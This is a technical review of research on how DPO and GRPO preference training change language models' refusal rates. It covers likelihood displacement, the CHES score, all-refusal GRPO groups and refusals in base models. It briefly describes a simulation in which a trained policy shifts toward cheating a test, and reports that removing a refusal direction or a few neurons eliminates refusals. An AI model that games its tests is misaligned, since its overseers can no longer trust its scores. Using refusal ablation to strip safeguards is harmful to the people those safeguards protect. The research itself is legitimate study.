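The other spellings differ only in capital letters or a leading space, so those gains are harmless. The displacement was harmless when the two tokens in the pair had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

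Displacement does not require limited model capacity, long answers, interference between many training examples or a supervised stage before DPO, although earlier papers had blamed these factors. It appeared with a single example and one-token answers in a model with 8 billion parameters, and also in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

### Why "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Every token z in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding, W_z. The model scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This score is written ⟨W_z, h⟩, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

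Suppose each list has only one number, which measures agreement, and "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Their scores are h, −h and −2h. The gap between "No" and "Never" is −h − (−2h) = h, so training widens it by increasing h. Raising h by 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but it also moves the model towards "Yes".

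The same rule applies to real unembeddings, which have thousands of entries. For a preferred token w and a rejected token l, training pushes h in the direction W_w − W_l, and every other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its unembedding aligns with that direction. If w and l mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one unembedding from the other removes most of their shared meaning. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the component of W_w − W_l along the unembedding of "No" had length 0.16, while the perpendicular component had length 3.14, so the push on h did very little to raise the logit of "No".

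Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token answers, the log-probability of w falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

⟨W_w, W_l⟩ + Σ_z π(z|x) · ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

The sum runs over all tokens other than w and l. The first term is large when the two unembeddings are similar. The second is large when tokens that align with the push already have substantial probability, so the model's current distribution also affects the result. Training also adjusts the unembeddings of w and l directly, which favours w and can outweigh the other effects.

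The reference model affects the size of the step DPO takes on a given pair, but the direction depends only on the model being trained and the two answers. So replacing the reference model would not stop a pair of similar refusals from pushing the model toward refusing less.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland had proposed a different explanation earlier in 2024, called the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer frees up probability, and most of it goes to whatever was already most likely. Razin and colleagues replied that this can't be the full explanation. In the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, h stays fixed during training, and training's upward push on the preferred token always offsets the squeezing effect, so that token loses probability only if h can change.

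### The CHES score

An answer with many tokens has many hidden embeddings, one for each point at which the model chooses the next token. Let H_w be the sum of these for the preferred answer and H_l the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of the pair is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where ‖H_w‖² is ⟨H_w, H_w⟩. If H_w is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H_l = (3, 2) gives 11 − 10 = 1, while one with H_l = (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4. The first pair is more similar, and the theory predicts more displacement from it.

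The score simplifies a longer formula in which every combination of two hidden embeddings has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in real models and set them all to 1. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. Because the embeddings come from the model, the same pair can score high with one model and low with another.

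The researchers also tested the prediction on ordinary preference datasets unrelated to refusals. From one of these, UltraFeedback, they took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking by CHES score, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. In all three models they tried, the groups had the same order by CHES score as by displacement. Training on low-scoring groups made the preferred answers more likely, and training on high-scoring groups made them much less likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

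Longer rejected answers tend to raise the score because they add more hidden embeddings, and nearly all pairs of these embeddings in current models have a positive inner product. The refusal experiment therefore used averages instead of the sums H_w and H_l.

The theory assumes that training can adjust every hidden embedding freely, which is not true of a real network, and it describes the change at one instant, not over a whole training run. For long answers, it also can't predict whether the displaced probability will go to good or bad answers. It explains why the preferred refusals became less likely, but the evidence that compliant answers gained the lost probability comes only from the experiment.

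### What restored the refusals

Razin and colleagues compared plain DPO with three alternatives. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. The second replaced the model's own pairs with human-labeled "gold" answers from SORRY-Bench, which came from many models. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers across three runs.

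| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

A fall of 59.2 is large. A 60-token refusal would lose about that much if each of its tokens became 2.7 times less likely.

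The last row doesn't fit a simple version of the explanation. Filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, yet the preferred answers still became far less likely. Particular refusals can therefore become less likely without the model refusing less overall. With the filtered pairs, the lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. A developer who monitored only the log-probability of the preferred answers could not have told the harmful run from the best one.

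The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which generally scored lower than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Keeping up to 15% of the data worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more was kept. That limit is in the same range as the estimates above for the share of mixed pairs, so refusal rates may start to fall when the mixed pairs run out and the filter adds pairs whose answers are the same type.

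The filtered dataset was also tiny, with about 19 pairs (5% of the training set) if the researchers collected one pair for each of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts. The comparison did not include a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data. The gold pairs are better evidence that the content of the pairs matters, although they also differed from the original pairs in who wrote and labelled them.

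The researchers also trained each model on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, about as much as with the full dataset, so a high refusal prior was not necessary for the drop. A strong tendency to refuse or to comply does leave DPO with few pairs that compare refusing with complying. If a model refuses with probability p, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of its pairs are mixed, which is 50% when p is 50% but 18% when p is 90% or 10%.

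The direction of the change is harder to explain. If training on two similar refusals moves probability towards compliance, training on two similar compliant answers might be expected to move it towards refusal, but it did not. One possible explanation is "semantic spillover", in which the gradient from one pair changes the probabilities of related answers in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this effect and suggests it as a cause of displacement. Refusals in these models may also have been fragile. Several earlier studies had weakened refusals by fine-tuning on data that looked harmless. But fragility alone doesn't explain the change, since training on the gold pairs left the refusals intact.

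The risk is greatest for developers who run DPO in rounds and generate new pairs from the latest model each time. If one round raises the refusal rate, the next will contain more pairs in which both answers are refusals, unless the developers filter them out or add answers from other models.

### Later results on DPO

DPO can also increase refusals, and Razin and colleagues did not claim that it always reduces them. In a later paper, *The Alignment Veto* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's refusal rate on culturally sensitive questions rose after SFT and again after DPO, reaching 18.6%.

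*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, offers a closer comparison. Each of its DPO pairs had a refusal as the preferred response and a compliant answer as the rejected one. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt, and their refusal rate on harmless prompts fell to 11%. The CHES explanation would predict this for pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies.

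The quality of the refusals, however, got worse. After supervised training alone, 32–45% of responses to harmful prompts were high or medium quality, depending on the training data. After DPO, 94–95% of refusals were low quality, about the same as in the untuned model. Displacement could produce this pattern if fluent refusals lost probability to clumsy ones, a shift that a 100% refusal rate would hide. Other side effects of DPO could also produce it.

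Papers from 2026 still treat displacement as a problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and related methods. Its method keeps pairs with similar answers, but uses them as rough evidence of what people prefer rather than applying the DPO loss to them directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss, and *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that process images as well as text.

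The main disagreement is about the cause. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which DPO's behaviour depended strongly on the supervised model it started from, and DPO mainly reduced the probability of rejected answers. This suggests a larger role for the starting model than the single-token experiment does, where displacement occurred with and without a supervised stage. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the SORRY-Bench experiment on newer models, so the estimate of how far refusals drop comes from only two models, both from 2024.

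### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

GRPO also lowers the probability of some answers while raising that of others, so it could have a similar problem. The evidence comes from mathematics and web search, not refusals. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that correct answers sometimes gained very little probability from training, or lost some. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, and define it more loosely than the DPO version by including answers whose likelihood rises by less than a small threshold.

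The researchers tested three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight answers to each mathematics question, and the researchers kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these questions, they took a single GRPO step, measured the change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and then restored the original weights. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely on a significant share of the questions. In two Qwen models, the likelihood of the correct answers barely changed on many questions.

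When the researchers removed the penalty on incorrect answers, the correct ones usually gained much more. The worst-affected questions had an incorrect answer that was nearly right. One question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. An incorrect answer listed all the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalised the correct list of primes along with the mistake.

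Deng and colleagues showed that GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 in effect trains a model to prefer the correct answers in a group over the incorrect ones. They also extended the DPO theorem to groups. As in DPO, a correct answer gains less probability when its hidden embeddings resemble those of the incorrect answers, which training makes less likely.

Dropping the penalties altogether lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. The researchers instead scored each token in an incorrect answer by how much penalising it would hurt the correct answers, and reduced the penalty on tokens that scored above a threshold. These were often words from valid steps, such as "prime" and "intersection" in the example. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also recommends reducing the penalty on selected tokens and keeping the rest of the incorrect answer.

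With this change, correct answers gained more probability in all three models. Average test scores were 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Those gains are small, because one of the five tests, AIME24, has only 30 questions, and one more correct answer there adds 0.7 points to the average.

The effect was much stronger in models that learn to use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed Qwen2.5 models as GRPO trained them to search for information and answer questions. The probability of correct answers at first stayed flat while rewards rose, then declined slowly from about step 60. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect answers began with a search that found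 the same documents as a correct answer's search, so GRPO was penalising good searches because of what the model did with the results.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty only when an action's probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible. It stabilised training and improved average results over plain GRPO by a relative 45% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

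GRPO avoids one part of DPO's problem with refusals. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, a group containing only refusals gets equal rewards and gives no training signal, whereas PairRM always ranked one of two refusals above the other. A reward model that scores refusals by their wording would reintroduce that ranking.

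## GRPO when nearly every sampled answer is a refusal

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing about complying from a group in which every rollout is a refusal. Suppose the model answers a harmless prompt with probability p and otherwise refuses, with a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. The G rollouts in a group are sampled independently, so they are all refusals with probability (1 − p)^G.

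| Probability of compliance | All-refusal groups, G = 8 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 77% |

The evidence on how much this matters comes mostly from mathematics problems, a puzzle and simplified models. One experiment involves refusals, but the researchers introduced them deliberately.

### What one group teaches

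An all-refusal group can still change the model if the training objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty still has a gradient, as Xin points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026). This gradient is zero at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical, but later it can do some harm. Suppose that training on other prompts has raised compliance on this one from 1% to 3%. About 78% of groups of eight will still contain only refusals, and those groups will only pull compliance back towards 1%.

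When exactly one of the G sampled answers complies, the mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The compliant answer then gets an advantage of √(G − 1) and each refusal gets −1/√(G − 1), or about +2.6 and −0.38 in a group of eight. GRPO therefore gives a rare compliant answer a large weight when one is sampled.

GRPO reacts just as strongly to a mistake by the judge. Suppose the model complies 0.1% of the time and the judge mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance. About ten out of every eleven rewarded answers are then refusals, and a refusal that is the only rewarded answer in its group gets the full advantage of √(G − 1). However, judges' errors may not be independent. Xin had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and measured a correlation of 0.53 between rule-based checkers' errors within a group. GRPO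 magnifies isolated errors, but an error that affects all eight answers leaves their rewards equal and so does no damage through the advantage.

### Average compliance hides the useless groups

A moderate refusal rate across a dataset does not guarantee useful groups. If a model complies 99% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, its average compliance rate is 50%, but 92% of groups of eight would have uniform rewards. If the rate were 50% on every prompt, fewer than 1% would. The same kind of split left Razin and colleagues with few mixed DPO pairs.

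Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove the general version. For one prompt, the probability of a uniform group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is convex in p. By Jensen's inequality, its average over prompts is at least its value at the average p. For a given average p, variation between prompts can therefore raise the expected share of useless groups but cannot lower it.

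They measured how much variation in problem difficulty added to the share of groups with uniform rewards while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one run with groups of four answers, 69% of the 800 groups they logged had uniform rewards: 55% were all wrong and 14.5% all right. The figure would have been 32% if the model had answered every problem correctly at the same rate, about 25%, which was the untrained model's overall success rate.

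Nie and colleagues report that, with groups of two, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. These percentages, and the averages they derive from them, are exactly what two attempts per problem would give, so "never" may only mean "not in two attempts". Some of the unsolved problems may have had a success rate of 10% or 20%. Similarly, if a model refuses a prompt a handful of times in a row, we can't tell whether it would comply 5% of the time, which GRPO can work with, or 0.01% of the time, in which case GRPO will almost never sample a success.

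Xin's groups of eight gave a similar rate, 65–67% depending on the checker, against about 10% if all problems had been equally hard. Xin sampled these answers without training on them, so the figure describes a starting policy. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found fewer wasted groups, 28–45%, when they trained six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had chosen 500 problems of medium difficulty, but in a 1.5-billion-parameter model about a quarter of the groups were still entirely wrong.

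He and colleagues also compared 245 configurations that differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. The share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Much of that link may not be causal. A small model on hard problems produces many all-wrong groups and ends with a low score, but it might score low even if GRPO could learn from every group. Their trials of remedies are better evidence that uniform groups limit training.

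All three sets of measurements come from mathematics, so they don't include a rate for refusals. They do show that uniform groups are normal in GRPO training, even on problems the model solves fairly often on average.

### How slowly a rare answer grows

Now suppose that sampling is no obstacle and each update follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. A rare answer still grows slowly, and a model with only two possible answers makes it possible to calculate how long it takes. Let Δ be the reward for compliance minus the reward for refusal. Gradient ascent raises the score for compliance and lowers the score for refusal, each at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, so the gap between them widens at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. The probability p in turn rises by p(1 − p) for each unit of the gap, which gives

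dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

The factor p appears twice because the rarity of compliant answers slows learning in two ways. The model seldom produces one to learn from, and a given change in the scores shifts a small probability less.

Solving the equation for the time it takes to reach 50% gives

T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 log((1 − p)/p)] / (2Δ)

With Δ = 1, a model that starts at 10% compliance takes 6.6 units of time to reach 50%, one that starts at 1% takes 54, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 506. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so only the ratios between these figures are meaningful. When p is small, the first term dominates and the time is roughly 1/(2pΔ). A model that starts at 1% spends nearly half of its time getting to 2%. Anyone who stopped that run a third of the way through would see almost no change in the refusal rate and might conclude that the reward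 wasn't working.

GRPO reaches 50% sooner because it divides by the standard deviation. In very large groups the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the equation becomes dp/dt = 2(p(1 − p))^(3/2). Reaching 50% from a starting probability p then takes (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)) units of time, or about 10 units from 1% and 32 from 0.1%. Starting from a probability one-tenth as high therefore takes about three times as long, compared with more than nine times as long under plain gradient ascent.

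Small groups lose most of this advantage. When G is much smaller than 1/p, nearly every group with any success has exactly one, and the average push on the scores is about p√(G − 1). This is proportional to p, as in plain gradient ascent, so rare answers grow slowly again, only √(G − 1) times faster than under plain gradient ascent. For groups of eight, that factor is 2.6.

A real model can give more than two answers, so it can improve gradually if the reward gives partial credit, as OpenAI's rule-based rewards did, rather than credit only for full compliance. The equation also leaves out anything the model learns from other prompts, which could lead it to comply sooner.

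### When two behaviours earn the same reward

Refusals and compliant answers also vary in style. A model can refuse curtly or with an explanation, and it can comply directly or after three sentences of warnings. If the judge rewards two styles of the same behaviour equally, the one that the starting policy already produces more often tends to dominate after training.

The research group Geodesic simulated this with a softmax over three actions, two of which earned the same high reward while the third earned less. The updates were equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. When the simulation followed the exact gradient, the high-reward action that started out more likely came to dominate.

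The proof is short. Under gradient ascent, the score of action i rises at the rate π_i(r_i − r̄), where π_i is its probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the current average reward. For two actions that both earn the highest reward r*, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities therefore changes at the rate

(π_1 − π_2)(r* − r̄)

The second bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes does something worse. If action 1 starts out more likely, the first bracket is also positive and grows with the ratio. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, had already proved the same result for a model that mixes several fixed policies.

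Chance has a similar effect when rollouts are sampled. Geodesic ran simulations in which the two good actions started out equally likely, and the runs ended very differently depending on which one happened to be sampled in the first few batches. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced these differences. Two developers who tune identical copies of a model with the same reward could therefore get different styles of compliance.

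Unequal rewards eventually override the starting policy. Another simulation had one action for completing a task honestly, which worked 80% of the time, and another for cheating the test, which always worked. When cheating started out rare, the policy first learned to complete the task honestly. With more training it shifted towards cheating, because exact gradient ascent in this model always ends at the best-rewarded action. When Geodesic sampled rollouts instead, some runs found the cheat early, even from a starting policy that had been safe under the exact gradient.

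The same thing could happen when a model is trained to stop refusing. Suppose it refuses a harmless prompt 99% of the time, gives a heavily hedged answer 0.9% of the time and a full answer 0.1% of the time, and that these responses earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. At first, the score of the hedged answer rises about seven times as fast as that of the full answer. The model would learn to hedge long before it learned to answer fully, and a training run of ordinary length might end while it was still hedging.

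Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence from a real GRPO run on GSM8K. It tracks internal features of the model, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts, and tests whether features that correlate with reward at the start become more common. The experiment trained only the layers after the one where the features were measured, so training could not change how strongly a given text activated them. A feature could become more common only if the model wrote more text that activated it. As predicted, a feature that initially correlated positively with reward became more common, and one that correlated negatively became less common. The features levelled off early, while accuracy kept improving.

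The analysis of this experiment uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. Selection depends on the covariance between the trait and reward. When every answer in a group is a refusal and all receive the same reward, that covariance is zero, so training on that group cannot select for politeness, brevity or any other trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, trait selection decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

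### Planted refusals that spread to other prompts

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose competing behaviours they knew in advance. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on two invented characters' answers to multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels. After training on 1,500 such answers, the model responded as each character about half the time, so it refused about half the questions under either label.

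The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model learned to speak as Alice nearly every time. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%. Accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero because the model now refused all of those questions, although the reward did not involve label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

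Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy for those figures by always taking the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy on label A rose from 30% to 60%, about what doubling Alice's share would produce.

Half of the sampled answers to a label A question were initially attempts to answer it, so this start was far from all-refusal. Training this model on one set of prompts made it always refuse another set, so a model that learns to comply with easier prompts won't necessarily improve on prompts where every sampled answer is a refusal. The transfer depended on which behaviours the supervised training had linked. With six labels, the researchers built a model that, after training on any three, would refuse questions with the other three.

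In another version, tasks were labeled by year. Training on tasks from 2025 left the model performing poorly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks fixed only that year. Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that such failures are possible, and do not expect naturally occurring cases to look like this. Training against ordinary refusals might well transfer better to other requests, because no one has trained the model to comply with one kind of harmless request only when it refuses another.

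### A passcode that GRPO never found

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) designed a puzzle called ColorButton to isolate the effect of never sampling the right answer. The model presses three coloured buttons in turn, choosing between two colours at the first step and among three at the second and third. Only one of the 18 possible sequences is the passcode. The model learns whether it succeeded only after the third press, so it can't tell from a failure which button was wrong.

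Before training, the model kept choosing the same two sequences, green-blue-red and red-blue-green. In one run, Gou and colleagues made green-blue-red the passcode and used groups of 16 rollouts. The model's success rate rose from 60% to 100% over eight updates. In the other run, the passcode was red-red-green and the groups had 256 rollouts. No rollout produced it, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates.

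The two runs differ in both the passcode and the group size, so they are not a controlled comparison. But the run that failed had groups 16 times larger, which should have helped it. If the model had pressed buttons at random, the chance of missing the passcode 256 times in a row would have been less than one in a million. The obstacle was that the model strongly preferred a few sequences. An agent that remembered its failed sequences and avoided them would need at most 18 tries.

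If each of the eight updates used one group of 256, the model made 2,048 attempts without producing the passcode, red-red-green. That many failures would be unlikely unless the probability of success on each attempt was below about 0.15%. At that rate, 68% of groups would contain no success, so a longer run could still have found the passcode by luck. Gou and colleagues claim only that the reward gives GRPO no direction until an attempt succeeds, not that GRPO would fail to learn the sequence after that.

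Gou and colleagues report a related failure in two text-adventure games. A "teacher", which was the same model with a record of earlier attempts in its context, scored much better than the model without that record. The model kept 97–98% of this improvement when it trained on the teacher's own moves, but only 9% in one game and 0.4% in the other when it played the games itself and the teacher corrected it token by token. They suspect that the model rarely reached the good decisions by itself, so the teacher had little chance to reinforce them. If they are right, more detailed feedback can't replace sampling the right behaviour.

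Training a model out of refusing may be easier than getting it to find a passcode. A model that refuses a question can often already answer it, and training on related prompts may make compliance more likely before any group sampled for that question contains a compliant answer. ColorButton had only one task, so there were no related tasks to transfer from.

### What the remedies do to an all-refusal group

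The simplest response to a group that contributes no reward gradient is to discard it. The average is then taken over only the remaining groups, which makes the update larger. He et al. tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 65.0% with plain GRPO to 67.1%. Discarding these groups removed about 38% of the generated answers.

Dynamic sampling goes further and generates replacements until the batch contains only mixed groups. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, popularized the technique. In the same comparison it reached 68.3%, but needed 1.8 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO. The number of answers needed depends heavily on how rare success is. For a prompt with 1% compliance, getting one mixed group of eight would take about 100 answers. At 0.1% compliance it would take about 1,000, whether the groups had eight answers or 64.

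Moving on to other prompts takes much less compute, but it drops the prompts that the model refuses most often from training. Every batch still looks normal because every group in it contains both refusals and compliant answers. The model's strongest refusals don't change unless what it learns on the other prompts generalizes to them.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, and they also make better use of each rollout. At 1% compliance, counting all-refusal groups as zero, the average push on the score gap with standard GRPO advantages is about 0.026 for groups of eight and 0.067 for a group of 64. Putting 64 rollouts in one group therefore gives about 2.6 times the push of splitting them into eight groups. Nearly all of this gain comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the average push is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), which hardly changes with group size,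 because small groups produce a nonzero push less often but the push is larger when it occurs.

In Nie and colleagues' experiments, 200 steps of training with a baseline GRPO variant raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to only 28.4% with groups of four, but to 81.7% with groups of eight. In tests on problems of medium difficulty, He and colleagues found diminishing returns from larger groups and recommend six to eight. But at 1% compliance, groups of that size would nearly always contain only refusals, and at 0.1% even 256 rollouts would usually include no compliant answer.

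A fixed baseline replaces the group's mean with a constant. Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes each of them less likely. They prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one of G answers is right. With groups of four, the fixed baseline averaged 73.8% on GSM8K over seven runs, and the worst of those runs beat the best run with the group mean by 34 points. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed, with the fixed baseline reaching 85.8% and the group mean 81.7%.

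These gains are large partly because the model's starting score was oddly low. It scored 25.5% before training, which is very low for a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026. He and colleagues list 66.3% for an older Qwen model a third of its size. The two teams may have tested their models differently, but some of the improvement could have come from learning to finish an answer or put it in the expected format. The model could probably do that often enough for even a weak training signal to help.

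The fixed baseline does much less for a rare compliant answer. In the two-answer model, an all-refusal group with advantages of −1 pushes the score gap towards compliance by an average of p per rollout, or 0.01 at 1% compliance. A standard GRPO group of eight with one compliant answer pushes it by 0.33. Averaged over all groups, the fixed baseline's push is 2p(1 − p), or about 0.020, slightly less than standard GRPO's 0.026. The theorem of Nie and colleagues is consistent with this, because the gradient it describes is proportional to the slope of p, which is close to zero when p is. But a larger average push doesn't always mean more learning. One method they tested had a smaller average push than the group-mean baseline but learned more, which they attribute to its getting some signal from every group.

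In a real model, lowering the probability of one refusal also raises the probability of other outputs. The rewards in an all-refusal group contain no information about what would be better, so the probability may move to a differently worded refusal or to nonsense. Razin and colleagues' DPO runs showed how hard it is to predict where displaced probability will go.

A variation proposed by He and colleagues adds invented rewards to a group whose rewards are all equal before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. When every answer is wrong, the invented rewards are small positive numbers, so the real answers fall below the new mean and get negative advantages. In a group of eight, these advantages range from about −0.35 to −0.81, depending on how many rewards the method adds. The method therefore has the same kind of effect on an all-refusal group as a fixed baseline, but a somewhat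 weaker one.

The method reached 74.1% on the competition problems, beating both discarding and dynamic sampling without extra rollouts. It also beat plain GRPO on GSM8K, 69.7% to 65.3%. But the same table lists 86.3% for the untrained model, so both methods made it worse at these easier problems. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the invented rewards only to all-wrong groups raised accuracy on the competition problems from 58.6% to 63.2%, which suggests that penalising failures can help when the model has plausible alternatives.

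Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. For a single choice between complying and refusing, a temperature of 1.5 turns a 1% chance of compliance into about 4.5%. But a higher temperature affects every token and can spoil the rest of the answer. In mathematics runs by He and colleagues, temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. They concluded that having few uniform groups was necessary but not sufficient for good results.

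A graded reward is different because it can score some refusals higher than others. Under OpenAI's safe-completions reward, a refusal with useful alternatives scores higher than a bare one, so a group containing both gives GRPO a training signal. That signal only teaches the model to refuse better, unless some of the rollouts also help a little with the request. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even trivial score differences can have a large effect. If half of a group's refusals score 0.10 and the other half 0.11, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed completely and half had complied. A reward model that scores some wordings slightly higher than others could therefore keep the updates large on a prompt that the policy never answers.

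## Matched checkpoints that lost their refusals at different rates

Base models, which have had only pretraining, refuse some requests, so a model's refusal prior need not come entirely from the refusals that supervised fine-tuning data often includes. In an experiment from July 2026, models that refused about equally often after fine-tuning lost their refusals at different rates in preference tuning, depending on which text had come last in pretraining.

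### Refusals in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions, each formatted as a user's message for the model to answer, to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% and 3%, so fine-tuning nearly doubled the refusal rate on harmful requests.

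A base model's refusals must reflect something in its training text. Some of that text may be ChatGPT's answers, which could have leaked into the web pages that developers collected after its release in November 2022. But chatbot text can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests and almost all of its training text is older than ChatGPT. Its refusals did look different, though. They were short and blunt, and the model often claimed not to understand the request or know how to help.

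In chat models, a single direction in the internal activations largely controls refusal, and removing it makes the model comply. Kissane and colleagues also removed this direction from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, which nearly eliminated their refusals and suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. The same operation failed on the base version of LLaMA 1. Fine-tuning may have built a mostly new mechanism in LLaMA 1, or the base model may have been too weak for a clean test, as it sometimes only repeated the instruction.

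Commenters on the post doubted that the newer models were base models in the usual sense. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, its pretraining data included examples of instructions and answers, as well as data that earlier Qwen models had helped to write. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. Other commenters thought the refusals needed no explanation, because assistants often refuse harmful requests and a model that predicts text should predict that.

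A small test in the same discussion supports this second view. Pythia 12B is a fully documented model whose training text predates ChatGPT. In a plain format that labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt first described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, though many refusals were clumsy in the same way as LLaMA 1's. The weights were the same in both cases, so a base model's refusal rate depends at least as much on the prompt as on the model.

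In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found refusals in more base models. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, Llama 3 8B refused 48.0% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 35.2% and Mistral 7B 15.6%. In each model, they found a group of neurons, less than 1% of the total, whose removal cut the refusal rate to zero. This is not surprising in itself, because they searched for neurons with exactly this effect, but removing the same number of random neurons increased compliance far less.

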